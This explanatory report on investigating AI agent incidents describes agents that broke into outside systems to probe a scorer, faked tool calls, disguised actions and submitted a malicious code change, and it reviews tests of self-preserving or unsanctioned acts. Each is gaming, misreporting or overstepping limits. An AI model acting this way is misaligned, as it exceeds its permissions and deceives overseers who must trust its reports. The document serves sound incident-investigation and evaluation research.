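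OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and how the benchmark contributed to the behavior. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and almost all the evidence came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the reasoning text to thirty. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, and the team used roughly $400,000 worth. According to The Indian Express, the investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

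The visit was planned for two days but grew to six, spread over three visits, because the evidence was repeatedly found to be incomplete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them in the transcripts. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were not there, and a larger check by OpenAI found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

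For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The team repeated its check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned how the agents had organized themselves only on its final day at OpenAI. The ministry could run the same check by picking 100 arrivals from warehouse X's own records and looking for the matching orders in the agent's log.

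Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the researchers could not read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, including deceiving people, helping other agents and tampering with records. Sol then investigated the most important examples, and the researchers checked what they could by hand.

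#### What the agents wanted

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues instead thought the attack was mainly a search for information about an automated scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

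The team had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. Sol labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping peers. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, and they note that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The percentages deserve little weight, but the conclusion that the scorer was the more common main motive doesn't rest on the labels alone, because an agent that already had its flag had less reason to steal a solution.

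Wijk and colleagues are more confident that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. Agents often said so in their reasoning, although the search for such statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. One agent refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the others did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

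The impossible tasks are the most useful unplanned experiment in this record. An agent trying to do a task as instructed and an agent trying to get a passing score may act alike when the task can be solved, but the first has nothing left to do when it can't. The agents on the board kept going and tried several routes to a passing score. Some worked on replacing the target with an easier one, others on altering the record of their actions or interfering with the scorer. This is hard to explain as confusion about what OpenAI allowed, and it looks very much like rerouting.

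Pursuit of a passing score does not explain everything the agents did, though. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them believed their score was already lost, which makes the sacrifice less puzzling. One researcher told the team that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Helping the group may have been a separate aim or a trained habit, and the record is not enough to tell which.

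The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. OpenAI did not use a scorer that did, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. The next test would be to tell fresh copies of the agents that the scorer does not read transcripts and see whether they still attack outside companies. If they did not, the false belief would have been necessary for the attack, even though the agents would still be willing to cheat. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test on the main model.

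### Why the record can mislead

The chain of thought can omit what drives an action, as in the option A experiment, and it can also contain rationalizations. One agent in the attack acknowledged that it was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Rereading that reasoning would not help determine whether the peers influenced the decision or the agent would have continued anyway. Rerunning the agent without the peers' messages would help.

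Reasoning text is therefore better evidence of what an agent had noticed than of why it acted. If an agent writes that it lacks permission, ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain what it does next, but we can conclude very little if it never mentions the rule. The Hugging Face transcripts may also have been unusually frank, since the agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Agents that expected people to read their reasoning might write something different.

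The record of actions can be false too. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which agents had falsified a tool call, so the transcript did not show what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not exclude more sophisticated ones. Their first search for deception had missed the practice. For the supply agent, the remedy is to compare its log with records it cannot alter, such as the trucking company's.

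Another problem was that Sol, the AI used to read the transcripts, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under an innocuous description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

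Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis, though they saw no specific case of this. They believe that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that no human team could have covered so much material in six days. People can misread transcripts too, and Anthropic had to retract its first reading of some transcripts from a separate set of break-ins.

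An investigator can reduce this risk by asking AI reviewers narrow factual questions, such as whether the agent had permission to use an account, before asking about motives. Using a model from another developer and testing it on transcripts with known answers would also help. If the reviewer accepts the agent's excuses in the test transcripts, its summaries of the transcripts under investigation are of little use.

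Some of the record was missing. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the board's software. Technical resets erased parts of many transcripts along with the agents' memory of them, and one agent later found messages it did not remember writing. Other transcripts appear to end too early. The team estimates it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

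A small gap in the record can hide decisive evidence. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its target, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. Losing interest for that reason would be good evidence that the attack was only a means to an end. But the agent's transcript stops shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

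The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a check against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent appear to have ignored a correction it had not yet received.

### What METR wants investigators to be able to do

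METR described a fuller investigation in July, before this one began. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would work.

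The researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behavior changes. All this could take weeks or months, so METR also supports narrower early investigations that establish the basic facts.

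The Hugging Face investigation was one of the narrower kind. Its terms ruled out examining whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more.

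Restrictive terms have applied at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

Deciding which incidents deserve a full investigation requires ranking them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases on two scales: overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown.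 Claude Opus 4.7 then grades each case to place it within its tier.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. These findings predate the Hugging Face attack, and the falsified tool calls make the conclusion less reassuring.

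The scores measure severity, so investigators can sensibly use them to decide where to spend their time. They do not show how common such behavior is, because METR chose 18 of the cases from its own evaluations because they were interesting and took another 24 from what companies had published. METR also included only incidents in which it had already judged that the agent acted deliberately against the user's intentions, so the ministry cannot use the catalogue to estimate how often an agent that looks this bad turns out to be confused.

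## Repeating the same situation to separate scatter from consistent error

The supply agent's log covers a single one-week run, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent would flood warehouse X every time or just happened to do so once. The ministry can find out by resampling, which means restarting copies of the agent many times from a point before the bad orders.

A single run can be badly unrepresentative. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same question about being disconnected to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, 30 times, and it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable in their data. Still, anyone who asked only once would have seen a definite answer, with no sign that the next one would probably be different.

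### Restarting the agent

Each copy has to start from the state the original agent was in. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents. They opened a fresh software environment, reran the recorded commands in order and compared each result with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps. They dropped any run with other differences, which excluded about a quarter of the 94 runs they tried. From each restored point, they gave the agent the recorded messages with nothing added and let it continue with new random choices.

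The ministry would do the same with its saved stock levels and case counts, sending the copy's orders to a stand-in for the ordering system so that no trucks move. It should keep the original sampling settings. Even with randomness set to zero, some scatter can remain because the servers' arithmetic varies slightly with load.

People and AI models are bad at finding the step where an agent went wrong, so restarting from the step that looks wrong may miss the actual mistake. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after the marked steps. For 66% of the marks, the chance did not fall. A human engineer marked some of the same runs, and the chance did not fall at five of the ten marked steps that the team tested.

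It is safer to restart from several points spread across the log and record how often the copies flood X from each one. Suppose 10% of copies flood X when restarted from Monday morning, but 90% do when restarted from just after the agent opened the monthly delivery report. The report would then be an obvious thing to change in the next test. Restarting from many points takes a lot of computing. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts for each failed run.

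### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Before restarting anything, investigators choose an outcome to score and write down its intended value. Suppose the ministry wanted the agent to send 100 pallets to X. Each copy's error is the difference between what it sent and 100, squared so that sending too few does not cancel out sending too many. The average error then splits exactly into two parts:

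Error = bias² + variance

Bias² = (average number of pallets sent − 100)²

Variance = average of (pallets sent in one run − average number sent)²

Bias measures how far the copies are from the intended value on average, and variance measures how much they differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

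The score runs from 0, when every run makes the same error, to 1, when the runs are right on average and all the error is scatter. Here are four invented sets of results:

| Pallets sent to X | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148, 149, 150, 151, 152 | 150 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 20, 60, 110, 160, 200 | 110 | 100 | 4,240 | 0.98 |
| 150 in all five runs | 150 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
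| 100 in nine runs, 400 in one | 130 | 900 | 8,100 | 0.90 |

The copies in the first row send about 50 pallets too many every time, so random error is a very poor explanation. The copies in the second row do more damage on a typical day, but they show no steady preference for overfilling X.

The third row could come from a stuck rule that sends 150 pallets to X whatever the inputs are. That row scores even lower than the first, so consistency does not prove that the system has a goal. An agent that reads the same outdated case counts in every run would also score near zero, as would one that always rushes to empty the central store. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a vague prompt can have a similar effect, because the model may fall back on one generic behavior, which makes it more stable across runs but can also make it systematically wrong.

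The fourth row shows that a high score does not rule out a goal either. If a system makes an error of the same size in a share p of its runs and is right in the rest, its error-incoherence is 1 − p, so a rare error will look like scatter. Kimi K2 Thinking forced its change through in 13% of runs, which would give an error-incoherence of 0.87 if each run counted as either a violation or not. Yet the rate fell smoothly when researchers gave the model fewer errors to fix, which would not happen if the violations were pure noise. Investigators should therefore look at the individual runs as well as the ratio, and seek a separate explanation for an outlier such as one run of 400 when the other nine are 100.

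### The Hot Mess experiments

In his essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether a powerful AI with the wrong goal would pursue it consistently, as people who worry about this risk usually assume. He noted that humans are intelligent but often behave in inconsistent and self-defeating ways, and suggested that more intelligent systems might be less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI*, on which he is senior author, tests the idea by measuring error-incoherence in language models.

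The main experiments used Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to their training. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which of the project's automatic tests passed. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the model's average answer was from the correct one (bias) and how far individual answers were from that average (variance). They then divided the total variance across all questions by the total error.

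The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers for each set. The variance for these questions therefore includes the effect of small changes in the prompt. An investigator who restarts an agent from exactly the same point would not see that effect.

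#### Longer runs

Hägele and colleagues found that scatter made up a larger share of a model's error the more the model reasoned or the more actions it took, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. They suggest that random differences build up over a long run unless something corrects them, but they did not test this explanation.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have produced the pattern. To check, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer samples had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They found the same when they split the software repairs by number of actions.

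This comparison accounts for difficulty, but the extra scatter could have another explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. The extra scatter would then come partly from the questions rather than from the models losing track of their reasoning. Either way, investigators should expect more scatter from an agent that has worked for a week than from one that has answered a single question. Making the same error every time is therefore more surprising in the long-running agent and deserves more attention.

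A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the natural difference between long and short samples.

#### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were more scattered. The researchers call that last trend noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

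To study the question in a simpler setting, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which describes a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each network started from 4,096 random points and took 2,048 steps from each, using its own predictions.

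As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they improved more at heading for the correct point than at reaching it reliably. But the networks always picked their most probable output, so the scatter came from different starting points, not from repeats of the same run. All the training examples headed for the correct point, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent did have that opportunity, and it pursued the wrong goal very steadily.

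#### Averaging several runs

Averaging reduces scatter but not consistent error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance but didn't change the bias.

While it investigates, the ministry could have five copies draft each order and send the average. If the copies are as scattered as those in the second row of the table, the typical error would fall from about 66 pallets to about 31. If all five drafts are for 150 pallets, averaging would not reduce the error. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging may be impractical when actions are irreversible, but it could work for orders that the ministry can hold until all five drafts are ready.

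### Objections to the measure

Much of the dispute about the paper concerns the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this in his reply. One of his co-authors wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the team revised its blog post to make clear that it had measured only this.

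RobertM also thinks the paper exaggerates the effect of size. He argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of three settings. Those two settings are the synthetic optimizer and a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The third setting, the only one that measured real language models, had mixed results, so RobertM's argument is stronger. He does not dispute the finding about longer runs, which the paper's authors consider their most robust.

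#### Bias needs a known target

The error-incoherence score depends on what the ministry intended. In the first row of the table, the copies sent about 150 pallets when the target was 100, and error-incoherence was 0.001. If X needed 150 pallets, the same five runs would have no bias, and error-incoherence would be 1. In an epidemic, officials may disagree in good faith about which target is right.

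Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target. When they removed the answer options from the questions about AI safety, they could no longer calculate bias and reported only how much the answers varied. Likewise, if the ministry isn't sure how many pallets X needed, it should report the spread of the results without the ratio.

#### Questions with right answers may not reveal unintended goals

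A model that gets a chemistry question wrong every time probably doesn't know the chemistry. RobertM complains that the paper counts this kind of bias together with the bias of a system that can do the right thing but pursues something else. He also argues that a deceptive system would behave well while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want.

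That reply works only if the system brings about the outcome during the test. A system that waits for a better opportunity would make only ordinary mistakes on a science exam. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore gives good evidence of how models fail at tasks they are trying to do, but weak evidence of how often they have other aims. Restarting the supply agent from its own log partly avoids this problem, because the test begins in the situation where the harm occurred.

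#### Different actions can serve one end

In some games, the best strategy is to choose moves at random so that an opponent can't predict them. One commenter on RobertM's post points out that a perfect player of such a game would look highly incoherent.

Investigators should score outcomes as well as actions, including the outcome the agent would be pursuing under each explanation. Suppose five copies of the supply agent send surplus masks to five different warehouses, but the recorded delivery rate is 98% or 99% every time. This is what one would expect from an agent that pursues the rate by whatever means are available. An investigator who scored only the number of pallets at X would have attributed the behavior to random error.

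#### The training objective may be wrong

Hägele and colleagues qualify their findings by dividing bias into two parts, the system's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the objective was essentially correct in their tasks. They worry that when the objective is wrong, the resulting bias will come to dominate, because better training reduces the other sources of error but not this one.

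If the supply agent's developers rewarded it for recorded deliveries, a more capable version would overfill X more reliably. In that case, the paper's conclusion that failures tend to become more scattered on long tasks would not be a reason to expect scattered failures from this agent.

#### Scatter has several causes

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measure combines problems that need different repairs. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the right information and still choose badly. The post suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that remain after both changes would be of the third kind. The post predicts that lost information is the most common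 cause, but reports no experiment. Trying both changes is still a sensible next step for the ministry, because an agent has plenty of time over a week-long log to lose track of Monday's instructions.

### Results from newer models

The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from summer 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same split into bias and variance for models released since, though several later studies repeat tasks.

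In the broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on web research and customer service tasks, five times per task. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which fits the mixed effect of size in the earlier paper. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The score is the same for reliable success and reliable failure, so it can't show how much of the error was scatter.

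Newer models also differ greatly in consistency. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, a Gemini model both succeeded and failed within three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, while OpenAI's Astra did so on only eight.

Other results show that agents often fail consistently. Shen and colleagues ran an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 software repairs. It succeeded every time on 77 of them and never succeeded on 28. About 48 tasks failed in an average round, so those 28 accounted for more than half of its failures. The most likely reason is lack of skill, which is another explanation for a low score that doesn't involve an unintended goal.

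*Memphis* (2026) describes an agent whose failures depended on the situation. Researchers gave an OpenAI model called Sol a simulated job that included finding lights and stands. They used numbered random seeds to create different versions of the job and ran three rounds. On seed 13, Sol gave up looking for lights in every round, and on seed 14 it improvised unsuitable stands in every round. Pooling all the runs would mix these failures together and could make Sol look erratic, even though it repeated the same mistake on each seed. The ministry should therefore calculate bias and variance separately for each restart point.

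### How many runs are enough

Thirty samples per question were enough for Hägele and colleagues because they were averaging over many questions. They checked this by collecting 100 samples from o3-mini for each science question, and found that the overall bias and variance stabilized at around 30 samples. The figures for individual questions did not necessarily stabilize, because rare answers kept appearing as more samples were collected. Investigating a single incident is like having only one question, so 30 restarts may be too few.

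Five runs are too few when the results are scattered. In the second row of the table, the average was 110 pallets, with an uncertainty of about 33 pallets either way, so the agent might have no bias or a substantial one. With 30 runs and the same scatter, the uncertainty would fall to about 13 pallets.

Rare behavior takes many more runs to detect than common behavior. If an agent does something with probability p in each run, the chance that it never does so in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behavior that occurs with 5% probability, the chance of missing it in 59 runs is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%.

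| True rate | Chance that 30 runs miss it entirely | Runs needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

The same calculation applies when none of n runs shows the behavior. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so 59 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 5%. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that places 1,000 orders a day and misdirects 0.1% of them makes about one such error a day, yet 59 runs would very likely show nothing wrong.

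Seeing the behavior once proves that it can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. One occurrence in 59 runs is compatible with any rate from below 0.1% to about 9%. Investigators need about 430 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. A larger change, such as the fall from 65% to 35% in Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors, would need only about 40 runs under each condition.

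All these figures are valid only if the runs are independent, so copies of an agent that exchange messages in a live system don't count as separate repeats. Investigators should also decide on the number of runs beforehand. They will overestimate the rate if they stop as soon as a copy floods X, and underestimate it if they stop after a series of runs without flooding.

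## Changing the inputs to see whether the aim stays the same

Suppose that restarted copies of the supply agent overfill warehouse X in nearly every run. A stuck rule, old case counts or an unintended goal could each cause this. To tell which one is responsible, investigators can change one part of the inputs and run the copies again. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* recommends disturbing AI agents in this way and interpreting how they respond, a practice it borrows from the behavioral sciences.

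If an agent is pursuing the hypothesized goal, its behavior should change when an edit alters its incentives, the means open to it or the facts that bear on the outcome, but not when an edit alters only names, wording, dates or formatting. Similarly, a commuter walking to the station will take another street if the usual one is closed, but will keep to the same route if the street signs are repainted.

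The hypothesis is that the supply agent pursues a high recorded delivery rate. All the edits below change the inputs to a copy of the agent.

| Edit | Prediction if the agent pursues the recorded rate | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| X logs goods on arrival | Excess at X falls | Something else about X attracts the shipments |
| Roads clear, so trucks reach every warehouse on time | Excess at X falls, because X no longer has an advantage | The same |
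| Another warehouse, Y, also logs goods on dispatch | Some of the excess moves to Y | A preference for X itself |
| X has a new name | No change | A rule that names X |
| The list of warehouses is in a different order | No change | A habit of choosing by position |
| The instructions state the same task in other words | No change | Ambiguity in the original wording |

The last three rows matter as much as the first three, because an agent whose shipments changed after every edit would be fragile, and nobody could tell what it was aiming for.

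### Scoring a small factorial test

Testing one edit at a time is wasteful and can miss a real cause, as Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors showed. In a factorial test, investigators run every combination of the edits. The invented test below has three edits, which change when X logs goods, what X is called and how old the case counts are. There are eight combinations, with 50 runs of each. The last two columns give the number of runs that overfilled X.

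| X logs goods | Name of X | Old case counts | Current case counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On dispatch | Original | 40 | 38 |
| On dispatch | New | 39 | 37 |
| On arrival | Original | 12 | 8 |
| On arrival | New | 11 | 9 |

Each factor's score is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of runs that overfilled X divided by the number that did not. With logging on dispatch, 154 of 200 runs overfilled X, so the odds are 154/46, or about 3.3. With logging on arrival, 40 of 200 did, so the odds are 40/160, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 13 for the time of logging. The odds ratio is 1.04 for the name and 1.2 for the case counts.

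All 400 runs contribute to each of the three comparisons, which is the advantage of the design. Even so, the true ratio for the name could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the test rules out only a large effect.

These results would be strong evidence against a rule that names X, and against the idea that old case counts are the main cause. They would not rule out a rule that sends surplus stock to whichever site has the highest recorded rate. One run in five also overfilled X when X logged goods on arrival, and the recorded rate can't explain that. Investigators should read those runs before settling on a single cause.

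### The Propensity Inference study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a much larger test of this kind. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 factors across 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models. Each workplace gave the model a chance to engage in "unsanctioned behavior", the paper's term for actions that violate norms or the users' intentions. For example, an assistant that chose which messages a chief executive should see could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant, and a spam filter could classify a security alert about an AI system as spam.

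The researchers deliberately chose six strategic factors and six non-strategic ones. A strategic factor changes how useful the unsanctioned act would be to an agent with a goal. The distinction comes from instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
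|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether its goal conflicts with the humans' goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | Date of the scenario |
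| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

For each run, the researchers drew a value for every factor at random. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of effects into a probability:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one factor. That factor multiplies the odds by e^c. The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behavior than a rise from 50% to 54%. An odds ratio of 2 is roughly a rise from 5% to 10%, or from 33% to 50%.

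#### How much the strategic factors explained

To divide the credit, the researchers fitted the formula four times: with the strategic factors only (A), the non-strategic factors only (B), all 12 factors (C) and none (D). Each letter stands for the log-likelihood, a measure of how well that version predicts the recorded behavior. The strategic share is

[(A − D) + (C − B)] / [2 × (C − D)]

which averages what the strategic factors add on their own and what they add on top of the others. If the strategic factors improved the fit by 30 points alone, the non-strategic ones by 40 alone and both together by 60, the strategic share would be (30 + 20)/120, or 42%.

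The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and slightly above half overall. It showed no clear trend with capability, although no models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were tested.

This figure is the strategic factors' share of the changes in behavior that the 12 factors together explain. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, instead attributes roughly half of all changes in behavior to strategic factors. In a check on a few models and workplaces, the 12 factors often explained much less than a version that added details specific to each workplace. The split also depends on which factors the researchers included, as AISI acknowledges. Adding another influential instruction to the right-hand column of the table would lower the strategic share without any change in the models. Järviniemi and colleagues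 say it is unclear whether a share of one half is high or low.

#### Which factors mattered

Giving the model a goal and putting its goal in conflict with the humans' goals each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by roughly 1.5. Of the clear effects these two factors had on particular models in particular workplaces, 92% were increases. Instructions to avoid misaligned actions and instructions about independence also had large effects, in the direction expected of a model that follows instructions.

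Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference to the models' behavior. This is the most important result for testing goal pursuit, because an agent that selects actions for their outcomes should stop choosing actions that can't achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues treat it as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. They add that some models may have missed the clues about whether an act would work, because these were often subtle, while whole paragraphs described the goal conflicts.

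The effect of goal conflict looks less worrying on closer inspection. It was largest in the newest Claude models, especially in a workplace where a user asked the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models often asked for confirmation instead of sending it, and the researchers counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. When they left out this workplace and three others where the behavior could be innocent, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

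AISI nevertheless concludes that the results support reading earlier alarming cases as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious and says the work provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions, because the researchers did not manage to model what the AI systems believed or what outcomes they were pursuing. That caution seems right, since a model that pursues a goal given in its instructions may just be following them, even though the study counts an instructed goal as a strategic factor.

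### Changes that keep the task equally hard

It is hard to be sure that an edit to a text-heavy office simulation is irrelevant. It is easier with a simple maze, because rotating the map does not change the length of the route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it to move one square at a time.

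They generated 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the agent ten times on each. The agent made more wrong moves on larger grids and on those with more walls. They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (swapped rows and columns) or exchanged the start and goal squares. All four changes preserve the grid's size, the number of walls and the length of the shortest route. None produced a statistically significant difference in any measure of performance. An agent with a habit such as "go right" would have failed this test. The CoinRun agent would probably have failed a similar test with mirrored levels.

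The agent behaved less consistently when the researchers added an object that looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the useless key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect this behavior comes from an association learned in training, since collecting keys is common in games.

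This looks like distraction by the key, though an investigator could easily mistake it for a second goal of collecting keys. With the door gone and the key left in place, the agent still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs. In the layout with two paths, it did so in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. The supply agent might likewise have a weak trained preference for something like warehouses described as "priority" sites. Removing the word would then reduce the shipments, but the investigator would learn nothing about the agent's main aim.

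#### What the model's internals added

An agent that makes a wrong move may be aiming for the wrong square, or for the right one while mistaken about its own position. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks used to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes correctly identified about 70% of the map's squares from the activity just before the agent began to reason. They placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but identified the walls poorly.

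The researchers then checked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe had recovered. Across the five grid sizes, 42% to 74% of them would have been, with the highest figure on the mid-sized grids. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of aim. Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. The probe also makes mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show that the recovered map caused the moves.

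For the ministry, the equivalent would be finding that the supply agent's orders would make sense if an outbreak near X were still going on. The ministry probably can't inspect the model's internals, but it can test the same possibility by giving the agent current case counts.

### When a clarification removes the behavior

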